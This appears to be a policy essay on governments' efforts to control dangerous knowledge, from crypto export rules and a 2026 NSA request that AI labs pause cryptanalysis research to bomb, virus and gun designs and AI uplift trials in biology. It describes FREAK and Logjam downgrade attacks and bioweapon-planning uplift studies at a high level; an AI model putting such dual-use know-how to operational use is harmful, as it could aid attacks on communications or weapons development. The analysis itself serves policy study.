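The United States lifted most of its controls on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with any key length after a single technical review, except to embargoed countries, and people could post public source code online if they notified the government. By then more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and software companies were warning that foreign rivals would take their customers. Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products in December 2000. Some licensing and reporting rules remain, especially for sales to foreign governments.

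### What foreigners could buy

Congress had asked for an independent assessment while the controls were still strict. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually instead of abolishing them, beginning with free export of products that used 56-bit DES. Most committee members had received classified briefings, and they said the public could debate the policy properly without that material.

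The study also found that the controls had weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Many companies did not want to develop and support two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one to everybody.

In June 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used ciphers much stronger than DES. A foreign bank or army therefore did not need an American supplier. The count is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because a niche program with a hundred customers counts the same as a web browser with millions.

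### Weak settings in 2015

Many web servers still supported the export ciphers after the controls ended, usually because nobody had switched them off. In 2015, researchers found two ways to exploit this.

The first, called FREAK, arose from the 512-bit limit that the export rules had put on RSA keys. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers, because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. An attacker on the same network could intercept a browser's request for strong encryption and change it to a request for the export version. A server that still supported the export version would reply with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had not asked for it. By then anyone could factor such a key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, and many servers reused the same key for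 long periods. The researchers demonstrated the attack by impersonating the NSA's public website. When they announced the flaw in March, about 37% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on export-grade versions of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. The flaw was in the protocol, so it affected even browsers that had no bug. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for the most common 512-bit prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

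These flaws appeared because designers had built the American limits into an international standard, and the weak settings stayed there after the law changed. Software companies fixed the browsers within weeks, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack on a large scale. But the episode shows that a deliberate weakness can outlast the policy behind it by fifteen years.

### Was delay the purpose?

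If the controls were meant to stop foreigners from getting strong encryption, they failed. PGP was available abroad in 1991, and by 1999 buyers could choose from many foreign products. But an eavesdropping agency gains a lot if most people don't use strong encryption, even when a determined minority does. *Clipper Chip*, an account of the NSA's internal debates, describes most of the agency as relaxed during the 1980s, because nothing as strong as DES could leave the country without restrictions.

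The best evidence of delay is the export version of Netscape's browser. The company had already built 128-bit encryption, but the controls kept it from most foreign customers until about 2000, a delay of roughly five years. Another example is GEA-1, a cipher that protected mobile internet traffic from the late 1990s. In 2021 European cryptographers showed that its 64-bit key provided only about 40 bits of real security. The European standards body responsible said that the designers had followed export rules.

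Other products might have stayed unencrypted even without the controls. Inman recalled that people adopted cryptography much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He explained that "there was no demand" outside governments, even when good products were available. Most web pages loaded without encryption until about 2017, long after the controls had gone. The controls probably delayed encryption by several years in products where strong encryption was ready to ship, and account for much less of the delay elsewhere.

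Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worth it, because records of what the NSA learned from weakly encrypted traffic remain secret. The harms are easier to see, and include weaker products sold to Americans, sales that companies lost and the flaws that surfaced in 2015. Inman later changed his priorities. Asked what he would do about civilian cryptography today, he said he would want to know how quickly researchers could get it into use, and he cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data.

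### The request of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to be confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. A Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. Its unnamed sources said Google paused in November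 and Anthropic in October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause.

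Until then Anthropic had published such work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should hold back a discovery while others repair the affected systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which is disclosed in the article. The joint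 statement cites her argument, which suggests that the two companies had some reservations about a pause.

The NSA relied on requests in 2026, as it had under Inman, because it had no clear legal power to stop the research. According to Geo News, the agency is now considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant AI-backed code-breaking results, much as it once read manuscripts. It is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own results, a stricter version of what happened to Davida. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become binding.

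In the 1970s, the NSA worried mainly that academics would teach foreigners to make codes it could not break. Secrecy then left businesses and the public with weaker protection. The 2026 discoveries are about breaking codes that everyone already uses, so secrecy protects users until they can replace those codes, and the NSA is urging them to adopt stronger encryption. The agency also used to ask to see finished papers, whereas the pause it now requests is meant to prevent the discoveries from being made.

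AI researchers are also in a different position from Hellman, who wanted to publish and had newspapers and the First Amendment on his side. AI companies can keep their results secret, and they have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". Because only a few companies are at the frontier, the NSA can reach most of the American research with a handful of phone calls. It could not do that with cryptography once the field had grown beyond a few dozen specialists.

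A pause makes most sense if the main danger is theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a spy cannot steal a method that nobody has found. But a pause does not protect against a foreign laboratory that finds the same weaknesses on its own. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. If the 90-day estimate is right, a Chinese laboratory could find the weaknesses while much of the old encryption is still in use.

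## What can governments do once a design is published or copied?

The NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research before they found anything more. Governments usually act later, when a design already exists and someone is about to publish it, has copied it or has put it online. The table orders four such cases roughly by how far the design had spread.

| Case | What the state tried to stop | Legal power | Copies by then | What the attempt changed |
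|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | An article on how the hydrogen bomb works | Atomic Energy Act | A few drafts, based partly on public sources | Delayed the article by about half a year |
| H5N1 flu papers, 2011–12 | A full account of two experiments | Export control law, in the Netherlands only | Manuscripts held by authors, journals and reviewers | Delayed the papers by some months |
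| Tinner files, 2007 | The spread of digital nuclear weapon designs | Cabinet order, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unknown | Destroyed the seized files, along with evidence |
| Defense Distributed, since 2013 | Online release of files for printed guns | Export controls, then state criminal law | Hundreds of thousands of downloads | Made the company screen its customers |

### Secret from the moment of creation

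In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had never held a security clearance. Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government obtained a draft and offered to rewrite it without the sensitive parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

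In the *Progressive* case, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the act, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment someone conceives it and only the government can release it (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The press lawyer Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show that it had ever classified anything in the article, or that anyone had leaked it. It only had to show that the information fit the act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act specified.

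In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of a magazine article on 9 March and extended the order later that month. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

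The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It bound the magazine and its staff, but not other people who could read the same sources. One of them, a computer programmer in California named Charles Hansen, put similar information in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. As a result, the appeals court never ruled on the "born secret" rule, which is still law.

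By suing, the government also signalled that Morland's account was close to the truth, which most readers could not have judged for themselves. Its lawyers then had to explain the danger to the judge. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* reports that they later said some of the material they had filed in secret was more sensitive than the article.

The magazine's supporters argued that if a journalist could work out the design, so could a foreign weapons laboratory. Four other countries already had hydrogen bombs. These points don't fully answer Warren, who worried that publication might save time for countries that had none, though nobody has shown that it did so for any country.

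### A licence to send a manuscript

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble ours. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had similar results. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity urged both groups to publish without the details others would need to repeat the work. The board could not compel them, and on 30 March 2012 it cleared revised versions of both papers, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012).

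The Dutch government could use export controls, because Fouchier wanted to publish in *Science*, an American journal, and EU law requires a licence to send controlled technology outside the Union. In a letter to parliament on 7 March, the Dutch health minister said this requirement applied to detailed information about the virus (CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). According to a 2015 presentation posted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), officials saw a licence as the only instrument available.

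The public-domain exemption did not cover Fouchier's manuscript, because it was not yet public and emailing it to the journal was an export. He believed the exemption for basic scientific research covered his work, but the government disagreed.

He first said he would submit the paper without a licence. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for doing so. He then applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

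Erasmus took the government to court anyway, calling the case "a point of principle for scientific research", according to DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling, because Fouchier already had his licence and the lower court should not have taken the case. Virologists with similar papers still had no reliable guidance on whether their work counted as basic research.

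The scientists objected mainly that export officials were acting as censors. They also argued that health agencies needed the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The licence requirement was only national, so Dutch officials had no say over Kawaoka's paper, which *Nature* published in May 2012, before Fouchier's came out.

A voluntary measure reached further. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year and decided themselves when to end it. It covered laboratories in several countries and delayed new results. It was possible because few groups did such work and they knew one another, much like the cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA around 1980.

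### Destroying files under UN observation

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs were Swiss engineers who supplied the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear official who sold weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the family's computers and papers. The files included digital plans for an advanced nuclear weapon, believed to be Pakistani.

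The Swiss government now held files it did not want. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advised it to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear powers together, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), an American research group. From spring 2006 the United States asked for the files. The Swiss justice minister said he refused to hand them over (Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA*). In November 2007 the cabinet secretly ordered the files destroyed. It later said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them and that it wanted to prevent terrorists and unauthorised states from getting them.

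The Swiss government destroyed about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes, on more than 80 drives, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case*. When the Swiss president announced the destruction in May 2008, he said IAEA staff had observed it (quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008)). This is about as much as anyone could ask a willing government to do with the files in its custody.

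Within months, at the end of 2008, federal prosecutors found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The justice ministry eventually destroyed those too (Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*). Duplicates were to be expected because the case had involved investigators in many countries, and the secrecy of the destruction order made it harder to search for them across the government.

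The more serious question is who had copied the designs before the police arrived. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reported that they might have reached other members of the network, or Iran and North Korea. Khan denied supplying them. Destroying the evidence could not show who had copies, and it may have made this harder to find out, because the original drives might have shown when someone copied the files. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* confirms that none of the seized drives survive, although the investigating magistrate recovered copies of some files. Iraq had created a similar problem for itself in 1991, when it destroyed its biological weapons along with the records.

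Preventing proliferation may not have been the only motive for destroying the files. The Tinners had apparently helped the CIA bring down Khan's network, and the files contained evidence of that. According to the Arms Control Association, a 2009 Swiss parliamentary report described American pressure to destroy them. A parliamentary panel found that the files had posed no immediate danger to Switzerland. The government could have locked the weapon designs in a vault and kept the rest as evidence. All three Tinners later pleaded guilty to smuggling charges under a deal that avoided a full trial.

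### Files that anyone can download

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a single-shot plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department warned the company in writing that posting them might be an unlicensed export of arms data, since foreigners could download the files. The company took them down. By then people had downloaded its designs hundreds of thousands of times, and other websites still offered them three years later (The Washington Times (2016)).

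The company asked the department whether its files needed a licence. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported the company in court, the department answered almost two years later, after the company had sued. EFF also objected that a publisher could not challenge such a decision in court.

In September 2016 a federal appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let the company post its files while the case continued. Judge Davis (2016), writing for the majority, relied on the same asymmetry as Warren. The company could still post its files later if the court wrongly stopped it now, but nobody could get the files back once they were posted. This argument made more sense for designs the company had not yet released, because many of the files were already permanently online.

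In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release within days. The administration then moved control of most gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules are looser. That change took full effect on 26 May 2021.

Export law normally doesn't restrict public information, and the short-lived American rule of 2025 likewise didn't restrict open model weights. The Commerce Department made an exception only for gun files that are "ready for insertion" into a printer or machine tool. Anyone who posts such a file online needs a licence, because posting it counts as releasing it to every country, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). Everytown, which campaigns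 for stricter gun laws, calls the provision inadequate in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*.

New Jersey went further. In July 2018, its attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing its files for state residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that can be used to print a gun or its parts, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer.

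These measures changed what the company does. For a few months in 2018 it mailed the files to customers on USB drives. Since 2020 it has distributed them online again, but it screens recipients and excludes people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says its releases in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to millions of downloads, which neither government can screen.

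### Is a gun file speech?

On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's First Amendment challenge to the New Jersey law. In its opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026), the court accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not that it always does. Anyone claiming protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The court gave the example of robbing a bank, which can teach others how to do it but is not speech for that reason.

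Judges are to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. These factors are difficult to apply to a design file. Defense Distributed says its files are "mere information stores" that, like blueprints, do nothing by themselves. New Jersey's law targets them because a printer can turn them into a weapon without the user understanding the design. The court did not choose between these views, but found that the company had not explained what its files were or how people used them. The company had turned down a chance to add those details.

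The ruling is therefore narrower than some supporters of the law suggest. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* presents it as confirming that states may restrict such files. But Josh C points out in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that the court did not hold that all gun design files are unprotected.

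In August the company asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with the ruling in Peter Junger's encryption case. In that ruling, another appeals court treated source code as speech from the start and said judges should consider what the code does only later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the justices asked it to, and it filed its brief on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision by early December. The New Jersey law remains in force.

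No court in these disputes has finally decided whether the government may stop an author from publishing. The hydrogen bomb case ended after a newspaper published similar information, the flu case ended with a licence, and the gun case has so far been decided on the grounds that the complaint was incomplete. The encryption lawsuits were also inconclusive. Defenders of free speech have reason to complain, because a restriction can block publication for months or years without a final ruling that it is lawful.

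### How much is delay worth?

Before release, the number of people who hold a file matters a great deal. Suppose each holder has a 98% chance of keeping it secret for a year, independently of the others. The chance that they all succeed is about 90% with five holders (0.98⁵) but only about 13% with a hundred, and with a thousand a leak is practically certain. Officials can also negotiate with five people, whose help they need because only the holders know where they have put their copies. Even if every holder keeps the secret, someone like Hansen may work the answer out independently.

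Someone looking for a design after its release will probably find it, because officials would have to remove every copy to prevent that. An order against a publisher makes this worse, since the publicity shows everyone that the design is worth having. Switzerland avoided publicity by acting in secret, but it then could not openly ask who else had copies.

Supporters of late controls reply that most people won't search hard for a file. Once it is gone from well-known websites, it takes longer to find, and a copy from a stranger may be faulty or incomplete. Legal risk also keeps reputable companies from hosting it. Everytown's *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D Printed Firearms Files* argues that even the State Department's requirement to register as an exporter kept Defense Distributed from posting gun files legally. This is evidence that the requirement affected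 one publisher, but it doesn't show that fewer people obtained the files, and nobody seems to have measured that well. The supporters' argument is plausible for an impulsive teenager, much less so for an organised gang, and hardly at all for a government.

Critics answer that the controls mainly burden people who obey the law. Fouchier applied for a licence and Defense Distributed screens its customers, while anonymous websites do neither. A lawyer for *The Progressive* warned that the government's talk of criminal investigations would lead writers to censor themselves. The argument that persuaded Warren and Davis, that publication is permanent and waiting is not, is also open to abuse because a government can nearly always make it.

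That objection is weaker when the delay is short and someone can use the time. Health agencies can prepare for a new flu strain, and software companies can replace a broken cipher. In 2018 the Seattle judge's order kept new gun files off the company's website while New Jersey wrote its law. A leaked warhead design has no comparable fix. But a country that obtains one still needs fissile material, and a delay of a few years gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to notice its efforts to get that material.

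## How much can someone do with a copied design alone?

A design specifies what to build, but its holder still needs materials and skill. If much of that skill is tacit knowledge, learned only through practice, a stolen design is less useful than it seems.

### Copying the first atomic bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on the history of bomb programmes and interviews with weapons designers. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test. According to the sociologists' newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent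 it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, but took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design.

The delays are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have delayed a bomb however good its designers were. Britain was slow even though it had people with the relevant experience. Los Alamos provides stronger evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

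The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgement. They had a professional interest in being hard to replace, but officials were worried too. In 2005 Linton Brooks, who ran the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said that the experienced designers still at the laboratories "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*.

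MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that states could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If designers retired without training successors, a later government would have to relearn much of the craft. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes this loss of skill among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

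### Three physicists and the open literature

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a secret test of how much protection secrecy gave. It asked three young physicists to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus, they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) names them as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden.

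Within three years the three physicists had a design for an implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two basic types. The project concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of it. Two critics at the laboratory had doubts. They checked the design with computer programs that the physicists did not have and got different results, according to the Nuclear Museum. Censors have blacked out much of the critique, so outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

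The experiment tested only whether the three physicists could produce a design that would explode if it were copied accurately. To build a weapon, a team also has to make that copy, find out why parts fail, and fix them. The physicists never handled plutonium or explosives. When they wanted an experimental result, they described the experiment on paper and laboratory staff sent back an answer. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a government would need besides physicists, including fissile material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

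The Nth Country Experiment is therefore compatible with most of what MacKenzie and Spinardi say. But it shows that keeping the design secret gave little protection against trained physicists with a few years to work on it. They were new to weapons work but not to physics, so the result is weaker evidence about people without scientific training.

### Why biological programmes struggled

Biological weapons allow a better test of the argument about skill, because they require no material as hard to produce as plutonium. If a well-funded programme fails, the reason is more likely to be a lack of expertise or poor organisation. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and compares five programmes. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) lists them as the American,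 Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

She argues that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so workers need experience with the particular organism. They also have to share what they learn, so good management matters as much as individual talent. The American programme did better where researchers and production engineers worked closely together. In the Soviet Union, a factory that received written instructions for an anthrax weapon still needed experienced staff from older sites and years of further work.

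Iraq's record is mixed evidence for her view. Its scientists made thousands of litres of biological agents within a few years, so they had enough skill to produce them. But their bombs and warheads were crude and would probably have dispersed the agents poorly.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It later killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. Lack of skill is not the only explanation for the failure of the biological attacks, because the anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain that would not have killed anyone however skilled the group was.

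Five programmes are a small sample, and all of them began before the internet was in wide use. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has since eroded some tacit knowledge. Whether it can depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses three kinds defined by the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what experts could write down but usually don't, somatic knowledge is skill of hand and eye, and communal knowledge is spread across a group. A chatbot can most easily supply the weak kind.

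Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much an attacker needs beyond the design. In January 2024 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not remove the expertise barrier, because new tools require new expertise (George Mason University (2024) summarises the interview). In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, take the opposite view. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest ways to cause harm need only the basic skills.

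### Trials of AI help

By early 2025, AI models were outperforming experts on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers then began to measure whether such models help beginners.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a later, much larger trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) covers problems that people can solve at a computer. In all three studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

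| Study | Participants | Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees with no laboratory experience | One harmless three-day experiment | 1 of 5 finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | Too few people for a statistical conclusion |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Three core laboratory tasks, over eight weeks | 5 of 76 finished (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Ratio of success rates 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
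| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |

The large laboratory trial is the most informative about hands-on skill. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory without a teacher, and the developers' safety filters were off. The groups with and without AI finished at almost the same rate, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

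Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chances, but they may have helped somewhat or not at all.

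The trial also gave some support to the view that basic skills are easy to learn. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so demonstrations can evidently teach some of the skill that text does not. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, which were simplified and did not require them to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

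In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offered another explanation for the weak result. The three researchers and a colleague, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original coding suggested that 56 people had chosen the right components and only 12 of them had succeeded, which made poor laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used both the right components and the right method, which raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

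Many participants therefore failed because they made bad choices, and the models had often given them bad advice. The 41% may overstate the group's manual skill, because the people who chose well were probably more capable than the rest. Still, in the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. Better models can most directly fix the advice, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

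The computer-based study shows how much the task matters. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

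Direct evidence on the latest models comes mostly from tests without laboratory work. In a small trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon. The new model helped them less than Kimi K3, an existing model, but the trial could not show whether any of the plans would work.

Expert judgement still seems difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

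*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews several systems that automate laboratory tasks, along with work by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that current models can already guide a user through demanding virology. It notes that none of this work demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. The evidence so far suggests that AI is removing the need to find an expert for advice, but it is much less clear how far AI helps with manual skill or with organising a team.

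### Running a model and making one

Copied model weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024, along with a detailed technical report. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on a single server with eight large-memory AI chips, and a competent engineer can run the model with free software. DeepSeek reports that training took 2,048 chips almost two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. Eight of those chips would need about 40 years to do the same work.

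Those chip-hours also leave out the company's earlier research and experiments, in which its staff learned what worked. Much of this knowledge is spread across groups. One understands the data, another keeps thousands of chips working together, and a third notices when training is going wrong. Someone who copies the weights can use the model and adapt it cheaply, but does not get a team that could produce its successor. Chips also limit use, because running thousands of copies at once takes many servers.

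### How fast trailing developers catch up

Developers with their own staff and chips can often reproduce a leading result within months. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on several mathematics and programming tests. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models with open weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. Sources gave Reuters a similar estimate of 90 days in the dispute over cryptography research.

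These lags are far shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to build the bomb with a detailed description of it, which suggests that skill in AI spreads quickly. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and rivals can learn from a successful model which goal is worth pursuing. Some developers may also have trained on a leading model's answers, which requires less independent skill. Models with similar test scores can also differ in what they do well.

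The developers that caught up were also unusual in having experienced engineers and thousands of chips. Comparisons of leading models leave out companies that tried and fell behind. The short lags are therefore weak evidence of whether a small group, or a state with few chips, could train a frontier model from a stolen design.

AI may help such groups acquire the missing skill. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to speed up a program for adapting an AI model. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot, and its task was far narrower than managing a frontier training run. Still, unlike a stolen bomb design, which cannot teach anyone to machine plutonium, a stolen model can help its new owner learn to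 train the next one.

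## Have arms control agreements ever limited design work and computer simulation?

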